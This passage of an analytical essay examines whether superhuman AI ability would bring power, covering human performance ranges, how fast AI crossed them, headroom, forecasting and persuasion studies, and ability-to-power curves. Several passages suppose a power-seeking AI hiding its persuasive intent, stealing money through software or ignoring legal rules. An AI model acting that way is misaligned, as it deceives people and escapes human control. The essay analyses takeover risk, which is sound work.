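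A ratio also makes sense only if the scale starts from a real zero. A range from 36 to 37.5 degrees Celsius is a ratio of 1.04, but in kelvins, which start from absolute zero, the same range is a ratio of 1.005. Ratios of modern IQ scores mean even less. In Wechsler's day, IQ was often a child's mental age divided by actual age, so the ratio had some meaning. A modern score only shows where a person ranks, with the average fixed at 100 and the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) at 15. Among 1,000 people ranked from lowest to highest, the 999th scores about 143 and the 2nd about 57, a ratio of 2.5. If the test makers had fixed the average at 1,000, the same two people would score 1,043 and 957, a ratio of 1.09.

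Output at work has a true zero, so differences between workers can be expressed as a percentage of average output. Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990), in *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, tested whether workers' output varies more in jobs that demand more thinking. The standard deviation was about 19 percent of the average worker's output in simple jobs, 32 percent in jobs of medium complexity and 48 percent in the most complex jobs. It was considerably larger in sales.

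| Job complexity | Standard deviation (share of average output) | Ratio of output, one standard deviation above average to one below | The same, two above to two below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19% | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Medium | 32% | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| High | 48% | 2.8 | 49 |

The 49 in the last row is an artefact, because two standard deviations below average in a complex job is 4 percent of average output, and an employer would probably have fired anyone who produced so little. With a standard deviation of 48 percent, a symmetrical bell curve would also give about one worker in fifty a negative output. Unless bad workers undo the work of others, output in complex jobs must be lopsided, with most people fairly close together and a few far ahead.

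In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) tested whether performance fits a normal distribution (a bell curve) or a power law, in which extreme values are much more common. In a power law, the share of people whose output exceeds x times the minimum is x^(−a), for some number a. If a is 2, a quarter of people produce more than twice the minimum, one in a hundred more than ten times, and one in ten thousand more than a hundred times. The power law consistently fitted better across five studies, which covered 198 samples and 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. They left out people whose only score was a supervisor's rating, because managers are often told to fit their ratings to a bell curve.

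The largest of the five studies covered 490,185 researchers in 54 academic fields. O'Boyle and Aguinis counted how many articles each researcher had published in their field's top five journals between January 2000 and June 2009. The power law fitted the counts better than the bell curve in all 54 fields. Their measure of misfit averaged about 24,000 for the power law and 44 trillion for the bell curve.

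That comparison is slightly biased toward the power law. The sample included only researchers with at least one article in a top journal, and they averaged fewer than two publications each (943,224 in total). A count with a minimum of one and an average below two was bound to fit a symmetrical bell curve poorly. Every co-author also received full credit, so the head of a large laboratory could accumulate articles that mostly reflected other people's work. Publication counts do have a long tail, but it would be a mistake to infer from this that brainpower does too.

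AI Impacts collects similar cases. In 1957 the physicist William Shockley found that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics contest for university students, a third of contestants scored zero and someone scored 100. Most people in such samples are already well above average at the task, so the full human range must be wider. AI Impacts warns that it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from general cognitive ability and how much from training or temperament.

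Modest differences in several abilities can multiply into very large differences in output, which would reconcile Wechsler's small ratios with these large ones. Suppose that scientific output is the product of five factors, such as memory, reasoning, energy, taste in problems and persistence, and that the best person in Wechsler's sense beats the worst by 2.5 to 1 in each. If people ranked the same in all five, output would range over 2.5 to the fifth power, or about 98 to 1. If the five are independent and each follows a lognormal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the range falls to about 8 to 1, because hardly anybody is extreme in all of them. Real abilities correlate to some extent, so the answer would lie in between.

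A researcher who produces a hundred times as much as a typical colleague may therefore be only two or three times better at each part of the job, and may have no advantage outside it.

### How long AI took to cross the human range

Development effort is easier to measure, at least crudely, because one can look up when AI matched human beginners and when it matched the best humans. AI Impacts did this for several tasks.

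| Task | At or near the start of the range | Near or above the top | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 1997 by a match, 2006 by rating | 40 or 49 |
| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 20 |
| Reading eye scans | 1996, already close to expert level | 2016 | 20 |

Chess has the best record of machines crossing the human range. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a 1957 program probably played at around 800 Elo, a beginner's level, although the source for that figure is poor. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but one match doesn't prove that it was the stronger player. Machines took the lead only in 2006 by the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings, when the program Rybka reached 2902. *A closer look at chess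 scalings (into the past)* puts the date at 2005, with a different program, and rates the best program of 1984 at 1631. If these figures are about right, machines gained roughly 30 points a year up to 1984 and nearly 60 a year after that. They still took two decades to cross the upper half of the human range, though they crossed it faster than the lower half.

The record for draughts is less clear. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) dates the beginner level to a televised demonstration in 1956, but the only evidence of the program's skill is that IBM's share price reportedly rose when shareholders saw it. At the top of the human range, the program Chinook drew six games in 1994 with the world champion Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had cancer, so Chinook won the title without showing that it was the better player.

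Go programs moved slowly through most of the human range and then very fast through the rest. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that programs had passed human beginners by 1987, and AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in 2017. According to Alexander, the best program in 1997 won a prize for beating an eleven-year-old who had given it a head start of eleven stones, and as late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in an even game. Six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won eighteen world titles, by four games to one. The human range would look tiny to someone who watched only those six months of the thirty-year crossing.

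StarCraft is a computer game in which players build armies and fight in real time. Rick Korzekwa's (2020) estimate runs from 1998, when bots could beat a new player, to 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional. However, AlphaStar played the game's sequel, and how it compares with humans depends on how fast it is allowed to give commands.

The only medical task in the table is reading eye scans, the photographs doctors check for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the back of the eye caused by diabetes. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* (Johnson 2018) uses the average of 14 ophthalmologists as the expert level. They caught 82 percent of cases and correctly cleared 95 percent of healthy eyes. The first algorithm, in 1996, caught 88 percent but cleared only 84 percent. A Google system reached 97.5 and 93.4 percent in 2016. Johnson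 estimates that AI took about ten years to cross the human range, but 1996 to 2016 is twenty years. Both estimates cover only the top of the range, since most people can't read such a scan at all.

The 2016 date applies only to one system in one test. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a later comparison of seven algorithms on 311,604 images from 23,724 American veterans. The algorithms caught between 51 and 86 percent of cases, and most did no better than human graders.

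Computers crossed the human range much faster in some tasks. AI Impacts (2020) found that they took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one at sorting photographs by what they show. On the quiz show Jeopardy!, they took two or three years to go from the level of a lesser champion to beating the best, though that too is only the top of the range. Most of the slow cases are games, and games may be unusual.

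These dates are strong evidence against the idea that AI passes from the worst human to the best within days. They are weaker evidence about human ability, for two reasons. First, much of the range in chess or Go separates people who have studied the game for years from people who have just learned the rules, and it would be narrower if everyone had trained equally hard. Second, years are a poor measure of effort. If the computing power available at a given price doubled every two years, it increased more than twenty million times over the 49 years of computer chess, while the number of people working on chess programs stayed small. A large company could have crossed the same range much faster by spending more. AI Impacts adds that past crossing times would be a worse guide if AI systems began to improve themselves.

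### Yudkowsky's concession

In 2025, a user of the social network X called the drawing of the village idiot and Einstein completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance between them, partly out of "youthful idealism". But he said that this was one of the few questions on which his peers had offered a clear bet against him, and that he had won it. He added that AI had crossed the distance in less than 7 percent of its 75-year history, and that it had arguably reached the village idiot's level only in 2024, with OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1.

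Seven percent of 75 years is about five years, which is short compared with the history of AI but far longer than many readers thought Yudkowsky was predicting. Alexander had illustrated the argument with an AI that reaches the average person's level on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's on 2 January. The percentage also makes Yudkowsky's case look stronger than it is, because it counts a year in the 1950s, when a handful of researchers shared a few slow machines, the same as a year in the 2020s. Most of the money and computing power ever used for AI went into the last few years, so the crossing took far more than 7 percent of the total effort.

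Some readers wondered whether Yudkowsky was also giving up the claim that there is a vast space above Einstein, which premise 2 needs. He explained that he was not. He had been wrong about how long AI development would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein", and he had not thought that anyone was discussing the space above Einstein.

His defenders have offered two explanations for the slow crossing that do not require a wide human range. One is that AI systems have uneven skills. A language model knows more facts than any person, but it needs far more examples to learn something new and may fail at jobs that most adults can do. If its wide knowledge makes up for weaker reasoning, its average ability can stay within the human range for years, even while it is far above humans at some tasks and far below them at others. Alexander had considered this explanation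 in 2017 and accepted that the unevenness was real, but he was still surprised by how often such uneven systems averaged out to within the human range.

The other explanation is that language models learn largely by imitating human writing. The internet has an enormous amount of writing by ordinary people and very little by geniuses, so a model can quickly learn to perform like an ordinary person but has few examples from which to learn to perform like Einstein. If so, the delay comes from a shortage of data, not from the size of the ability gap between the two people. This explanation would be more convincing if progress had visibly slowed when models reached the ordinary human level. Critics point out that some measures, such as the length of the tasks that models can complete, kept rising at a steady or even increasing rate.

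### Mathematics

Mathematics offers a test of the imitation explanation, because an AI system can go beyond its human examples there. A computer can check whether an answer or a formal proof is correct, so developers can train a model by having it attempt many problems and rewarding successful attempts. If a lack of brilliant examples slowed AI down, it should have improved quickly in mathematics even beyond the level of ordinary people.

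Language models improved quickly at mathematics. In 2021 they still got many primary-school word problems wrong. In July 2025 two of them reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by solving five of the six problems. This fits the imitation explanation, but a gold medal is not the top of the human range, because the best research mathematicians are far more capable than Olympiad contestants.

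Language models went from primary-school problems to the gold-medal standard in about four years, while chess programs took decades to get from beginner to champion. This makes it hard to treat the board games as typical. But the comparison depends heavily on the starting date. In 1956 a program called the Logic Theorist was already proving theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, and counting from then, AI took nearly seventy years to reach the gold-medal standard. That count is unfair to language models, which owe very little to the Logic Theorist, but the decades counted for chess also span several generations of quite different programs. Developers have also put vastly more money and computing power into language models than into chess programs.

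Mathematics is also unusual because a computer can check its answers. We should not expect the same speed in politics or business, where it may take years to find out whether a decision was right, and a model cannot try again thousands of times.

The Olympiad is also a poor measure of ability above its own level, because a brilliant student and a system that could solve much harder problems can both get a perfect score.

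## How much room lies above the best humans

Many tasks have a ceiling, as the Olympiad does, though it is rarely as easy to see as a perfect score. Grace calls the room for improvement above the best human level "headroom". She guesses that the tasks that will matter have a lot of it, but she doesn't think this is obvious. Premise 2 depends on her guess being right, because without much headroom, human differences wouldn't be small compared with what is possible.

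"The best human level" can mean the best person or the best group, and working in a group helps much more with some tasks than with others. Grace imagines mathematics problems graded by difficulty, where several people can solve grade 9 but nobody can solve grade 10, so humanity as a whole can't either. The first AI to solve grade 10 would be only slightly better than the best mathematician, but it would be ahead of everyone put together.

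### What limits performance

A careful child can learn never to lose at tic-tac-toe, so even the most intelligent possible opponent can do no better than draw with that child. Other tasks leave little room for improvement because people already get most of the value from them. Grace suggests that forks are about 95 percent as good as they can be. If so, even the most brilliant designer could make a fork only about 5 percent better than today's.

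Computation sets a different kind of limit. Suppose the only way to open a lock is to try every setting of a row of on-off switches. Each extra switch doubles the work, so a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more switches in the same time (2 to the 20th power is about a million). A cleverer method can avoid the search for some problems, but not for all. Mathematicians have proved that when chess is extended to larger and larger boards, the time any method needs to find perfect moves grows exponentially.

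A machine can be much closer to perfect than any person, even at a task too hard for anybody to do perfectly. Nobody knows how to play perfect chess, even on the ordinary board, but the best programs have ratings above 3500, while the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. The two ratings come from separate pools of players, so the gap is approximate, but it is clearly large.

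Grace expects a lot of room above the best humans in contests, where the value of skill depends on the opponent's skill. A player keeps gaining from improvement as long as the opponents keep improving too. But this may not increase what there is to win. If superb AI prosecutors face superb AI defence lawyers, for example, the courts may reach much the same verdicts as before.

Grace also expects room above the best humans where speed is valuable and thinking takes up most of the time, and where people use inefficient methods. People can keep only a few digits in mind, so someone could have predicted, before calculators existed, that machines would be far faster at arithmetic. She notices that she seems to use her intuitions about water to think about the economy. A mind with machinery designed for economics might do better.

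### Small errors in a chaotic system

A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its present state soon grow into large ones. Weather is the standard example, and Grace thinks AI probably can't predict it much further ahead than humans can.

Suppose that the error in a forecast doubles each day. If the error today is e, the error after t days is e × 2^t. The forecast is useful until its error reaches some limit L, which happens after

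t = log₂(L/e) days

Take a forecast of a storm's position that becomes useless once it is wrong by 320 kilometres.

| Error today | Days until the error reaches 320 km |
|---|---|
| 10 km | 5 |
| 5 km | 6 |
| 2.5 km | 7 |
| 0.31 km | 10 |
| 1 cm | 25 |

Each halving of the error in locating the storm extends the forecast of its position by one day. Locating it a million times more accurately, to within a centimetre, would therefore add only about 20 days.

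The real atmosphere may be harder still to predict. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that small disturbances can grow faster than large ones, so each halving of the initial error extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first halving added a day, the next half a day, the next a quarter, and so on, all the halvings together would add only two days. Meteorologists often put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at around two weeks.

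Part of the error in a forecast comes from flaws in the forecasting model, so a better model can predict further ahead with the same measurements. An extra day of warning is very valuable to a town that has to evacuate before a hurricane, but it is a much smaller advantage than chess programs have over the best humans.

Chaos also limits prediction more than control, because someone who keeps watching and correcting does not need an accurate long-range forecast. For example, anyone can carry a leaf across the road, even though nobody can predict where it would land if dropped in the wind.

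Grace describes a possible world in which uncertainty overwhelms any scheme more than slightly more complicated than today's. Whether advanced AI would face such a world depends on how errors build up. If each step of a plan independently succeeds 90 percent of the time, the plan is more likely than not to work only if it has six steps or fewer. At 95 percent the limit is 13 steps, and at 99 percent it is 68. Halving the failure rate roughly doubles the length of plan that is likely to work, whereas halving the error in the storm forecast adds only one day. A planner who can recover from mistakes could manage longer plans, while an opponent who exploits every mistake would shorten them.

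### The physical case for large headroom

Bostrom and Yudkowsky have argued from physics that minds far more capable than ours are possible. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom notes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. This ratio of ten million to one overstates the difference, because a neuron does more in one firing than a processor does in one cycle.

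Signal speed limits the size of a mind, because its parts can work closely together only if they exchange signals quickly. Nerve fibres carry signals at no more than about 120 metres a second, and light travels more than two million times faster. If a signal must cross the whole mind within 5 milliseconds, a brain can be at most 60 centimetres wide, while a machine that used light could be 1,500 kilometres wide.

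Bostrom also compares people and computers on memory and copying. People can hold only about four or five items in mind at once, while engineers can give a computer more working memory by adding chips. Each new surgeon takes many years to train, but once a program has learned a skill, its owner can copy the program in minutes.

Yudkowsky (2008) calculated in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* that a human mind running a million times faster, with no other improvement, would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds.

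These comparisons are good evidence that machines could think faster than people and in much larger numbers. They are weaker evidence that a machine could have better ideas, since a dog's mind running a million times faster would probably still not discover calculus. Bostrom treats having better ideas as a separate kind of superiority from speed and numbers.

Faster thinking also shortens only the part of a project spent thinking. If a new drug needs four years of thought and six years of trials, a mind a million times faster would finish the thinking in about two minutes, but the trials would still take six years. Grace gives medicine as an example of a field where progress might not be extremely fast even during a golden age of science.

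### Forecasting world events

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI is far better than people at chess, but they think few real-world tasks are like chess. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, they argue that many other areas have a high "irreducible error", which nobody can avoid because events are partly random, and that people already perform close to this limit.

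They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

Irreducible error has an exact meaning in forecasting. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event's true chance is q and the forecaster says f, then

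expected score = q(1 − q) + (f − q)²

No forecaster can reduce the part of the score that comes from chance. If the true chance is 30 percent, somebody who says 40 percent can expect a score of 0.22, and a perfect forecaster can expect 0.21. An error of ten percentage points worsens the expected score by only 0.01, which is tiny compared with the effect of luck, so a much better forecaster may look only slightly better.

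But the "true chance" depends on what a forecaster can find out. An election may look like a coin toss to a newspaper reader and nearly certain to someone who has seen early counts from every district. De Neufville (2026) explains in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that this helps AI because a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. He is an experienced forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, whose system has read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and searched Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. A year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he changed his mind, partly because the models had begun to solve important open problems in mathematics.

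The forecasting site Metaculus scores the combined forecast of the ten best bots against that of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question for six seasons, where zero means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
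| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals won again in the summer of 2026, but by a tiny margin. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 94 percent of the time. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot. In the spring, according to Metaculus, the professionals had done better on 64 percent of the 99 shared questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

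A second comparison uses superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, found several AI systems statistically level with the superforecasters' median forecast. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above that median on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. But the superforecasters last made predictions for the comparison in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a financial interest, but the institute itself says its estimate grows less reliable over time.

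Some evidence suggests that people and AI are both close to a limit on these market questions. Forecasters see the current market price before they answer. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested whether any of the benchmark's 527 entrants, human or AI, had done better than repeating that price. After a correction for the number of tests, none had, though Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came close. This result would be expected if market prices already contain most of the available information. It is weaker evidence about questions that few people have bet on.

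None of these comparisons shows AI meaningfully ahead of a trained human team, so Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction has held up so far. The comparisons don't test it exactly, because Metaculus questions cover everything from elections to the number of cars Tesla will deliver. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of their essay, counts the forecasting and persuasion predictions among those that are already false or soon will be. Calling the forecasting prediction already false would be premature. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions, but treats conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, as a remaining challenge.

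A tie is also hard to interpret, because bots would reach one whether they were about to overtake people or to stop improving. In July 2026 Alexander proposed waiting to see which happens. If AI levels off near the best humans, Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about other skills too, and if it keeps improving, it may gain similar leads in other skills. The bots gained about 19 points between the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026 and one more by the summer, but one season is too short to show whether they have plateaued.

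Speed can be worth a lot of money even without greater accuracy. One company founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. A person could spend hours finding one badly priced bet, while an AI can look through hundreds of markets every week. The founder didn't expect to repeat this, because his AI had already made the easy profits and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest.

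### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

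| Human persuaders | Points moved, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI's lead over the debaters, measured within each study, fell from 6.0 to 4.1 points. In the two studies with debaters and members of the public, no individual was estimated to be more persuasive than the AI.

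The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, so it was not clearly better than a champion debater word for word. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far opinions moved, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Outside an experiment nobody imposes those limits, so the AI's volume counts as part of its ability.

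The researchers also tested behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a professional fundraising firm. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence per person and the AI by about 21 pence, more than three times as much.

This nearly refutes Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion. The AI beat trained humans by enough to undermine the idea that experts are already near the limit of persuasion. But changing one's mind about a policy isn't acting against one's own interest. The donors did give up money they could have kept, but it was at most £1 that they had only just received, and many may have been glad to help children. The humans also had to work without tools, because the researchers disabled copying and pasting. A stricter test would measure whether AI is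 better than a skilled fraudster at getting people to hand over their savings, but it would be hard to run ethically.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that AI was more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. These results don't test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because the experiments compared AI with advertisements rather than with trained human persuaders.

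The effects of persuasion also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations with an AI would sustain or strengthen the effect.

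Audiences can also build up defences. Grace suggests that if advertisements became much better, people would soon develop much better "immune responses". *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive, and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that teaching people about AI gave them some protection. But someone has to disclose the intent, and an AI trying to gain power would have good reason to hide it.

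### The tasks that matter for power

Headroom matters to the argument only in tasks that could bring power, such as those on Bostrom's list. Breaking into software and designing weapons probably have the most headroom. Much of the work of breaking into software is thinking, and a program can immediately test whether an attack works. Designing a weapon also takes a lot of thinking, but somebody still has to build and test it. AI is already more persuasive than experts in text, but people have limited attention and soon drift back towards their old views. Trading on better forecasts can make the first successful AI rich, but each badly priced bet pays only once. The headroom in political strategy is the most uncertain, because success depends on how other people will react over months or years, and nobody has measured how much better a planner could be than the best human strategist.

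An AI would not need headroom in all of these tasks. It could choose plans that rely mostly on its strengths, such as stealing money through software if it couldn't earn enough by predicting elections. Tasks with little headroom would be harder to avoid if its plan needed many people to cooperate, because it would then have to predict or influence what they did.

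## Whether more ability brings more power

A system can be far better than any person at a task and still gain little power from that ability. Power also takes money, equipment, time and people's cooperation, and a clever plan may be useless without them. Someone who thinks power saturates can therefore accept that AI will far surpass humans at chess, mathematics or programming, and deny only that this will give it much more control over what happens.

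### Intelligence as one input among several

The marginal return on an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, with the other inputs held fixed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, applies this idea to intelligence in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He illustrates it with an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Once every plane has a pilot, hiring more pilots adds very little. Amodei suggests asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon.

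Amodei lists five things that could hold back even a very intelligent system. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so a cure for cancer may take some minimum time however good the researchers are. Data may also be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and a superintelligent physicist might do little better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. Laws, habits and governments slow things down, and he thinks they have greatly reduced the benefits of nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts. Finally, nothing travels faster than light, and computation needs a minimum amount of energy for every bit it erases.

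A simple formula shows how such limits produce saturation. Suppose a research group spends half its time thinking and the other half on everything else, such as running experiments, building equipment and waiting for permission. If it learns to think a times as fast while the rest takes as long as before, its output compared with today's is

output = 1/(0.5/a + 0.5)

Thinking twice as fast raises output to 1.33 times its original level, and thinking ten times as fast raises it to 1.82 times. Even infinitely fast thinking could only double it. The formula limits what the group can do with its intelligence while half of the work takes as long as before, but it doesn't limit intelligence itself. Its estimates are a little too low, because a group that thought better might also choose its experiments better and need fewer of them.

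Some of Amodei's limits would apply differently to an AI that was trying to gain power. He includes legal and social constraints but assumes the AI respects them, and he says an AI with bad aims would be a separate case. Such an AI could ignore the rules on clinical trials, though it would still have to deal with the people who enforce them.

Amodei doesn't think superhuman intelligence would add very little. He estimates that biology produces about one major discovery a year, usually a new technique for measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of the field's progress. He thinks they could come at least ten times as fast if there were many more talented researchers. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Some discoveries also came long after they became possible. Biologists had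 known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes.

The CRISPR example is less decisive than it looks, because biologists know thousands of odd facts about bacteria and only hindsight shows which one was worth 25 years of attention. A more intelligent biologist might have spotted it at once or had to test hundreds of others first. Amodei also runs a company that sells artificial intelligence, so he has a financial interest in its returns being high. But his examples show that a lack of ideas sometimes limits progress, even in a field known for slow experiments.

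### Power that comes from tools and other people

Grace's Stone Age genius lacks both modern tools and people to work with. At best she can go to an occasional large meeting of tribes, while the average modern American has banks, global messaging and millions of strangers to trade with. History supports Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on technology, since people with brains much like ours lived as hunter-gatherers for well over a hundred thousand years before human power began to increase enormously.

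This history shows that power can grow without intelligence growing, but not that intelligence can grow without adding power, because somebody had to invent the tools. A better test compares people in the same society, who have access to the same tools. Grace thinks this comparison also supports the saturation view, since geniuses today live much like everyone else. In her account, people get most of what they have by buying a small share of what their whole society has produced. Someone twice as clever as anybody else may earn a larger share, but can't buy technology that is twice as good, because nobody has made it.

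The Manhattan Project is her example on a larger scale. Even with von Neumann among them, about a hundred thousand people needed several years to build the first atomic bombs. She argues that people who expect an AI slightly smarter than a human to invent better weapons by itself are confusing what one person can do with what a society can do, and so are wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

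An AI could learn much of what society knows by reading the internet. It might miss what people learn only by working alongside others, or what engineers have built into a factory without writing it down. Grace guesses that AI systems would nevertheless be better than people at absorbing knowledge and at coordinating. But their power would depend partly on what people allowed them to do, such as hold a job, own property or sign a contract. If a company owns an AI and keeps everything the AI earns, the AI's ability makes the company more powerful, but not necessarily the AI.

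### Three curves from ability to power

How much a large capability gap matters depends on the shape of the curve linking capability to power. Suppose an ordinary person has a capability of 1 and a power of 1, and the most able human has a capability of 2. On the flattening curve, power follows the research group's formula. On the proportional curve, power equals capability. On the threshold curve, power stays at 1 until capability reaches 5, then jumps to 100.

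| Capability | Power if the curve flattens | Power if it is proportional | Power if there is a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary person) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 (most able human) | 1.33 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 1,000 | 100 |

If power levels off as ability rises, an AI a thousand times as capable as an ordinary person might have only twice that person's power. That would be reassuring in most situations, but less so in a fight, where a side twice as strong as its rival wins 94 percent of the time under the contest function with an exponent of 4. The levelling off protects the weaker side only if it happens at a level of power that others can match, alone or together.

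If power is proportional to capability, each step up in capability adds the same amount of power, at the human level as anywhere else. If power instead depends on crossing a threshold, where a gap falls matters more than its size. With a threshold of 5, two AIs with capabilities of 4.9 and 5.1 would be nearly equal in ability but extremely unequal in power, while two with capabilities of 10 and 1,000 would be equal in power. Code-breaking works somewhat like this, because someone who has almost found the key may still be unable to read a word of the message.

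Yudkowsky's comparison between humans and chimpanzees may be another example of a threshold. A small improvement in our ancestors' brains could eventually have led to cities and aircraft if it made them just good enough at copying one another for knowledge to build up faster than people forgot it. The threshold explanation also accounts for the long delay between the improvement and those results, since the knowledge took many thousands of years to accumulate. But it gives no reason to expect a second threshold above the human level.

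Capability has no natural unit, so stretching the scale can make these curves look steeper or flatter. But it can't remove a ceiling on power or move a threshold from above the best human to below. The disagreement is therefore substantive. It is about whether power has a ceiling, how far that ceiling is above present human power, and whether power jumps at some level of capability beyond ours.

Studies of people cover only the first two rows of the table. In those rows, the threshold curve gives the least power for a given ability, even though it is far more dangerous than the flattening curve. So a finding that geniuses are no more powerful than other people would not be enough to show that power saturates.

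### Ability, office and income

The effects of ability in those two rows are at least measurable. Grace reports that people with an IQ of 130, about the top 2 percent, earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. She adds that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. Many people who become famous for their intelligence, such as writers and comedians, do so by displaying it to an audience. Scientists and engineers, who use theirs to make decisions about the world, less often become rich and famous, though she allows that this may only reflect which fields reward a few top people the most.

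The best evidence on political office comes from Sweden, where nearly all young men used to take an intelligence test for military service. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2016) linked these scores to the later careers of men born between 1951 and 1980. The scores run from 1 to 9, with a population average of 5.1 and a standard deviation of 1.9.

| Group | Average score | Standard deviations above the population average |
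|---|---|---|
| Elected local councillors | 5.9 | 0.42 |
| Mayors | 6.3 | 0.63 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.68 |
| Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees | 6.7 | 0.84 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.89 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.21 |

Average ability rises with each step from the council to parliament. Coming from an able family explains only part of this, because 70 percent of the gap in scores between politicians and the population remains when Dal Bó and colleagues compare politicians with their siblings. But the gap is modest, since about one Swedish man in four scores higher than the average member of parliament if scores follow a bell curve.

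Doctors score well above politicians and chief executives, but they do not govern, and they earn about a third as much as the heads of large firms. Some of them presumably preferred medicine to politics, so the table reflects what people wanted as well as what they could get. Personality matters too, as the army's psychologists also rated men for leadership, and chief executives and members of parliament scored higher than doctors. These results come from one peaceful democracy in which parties choose the candidates, and they might differ where people seize office by force.

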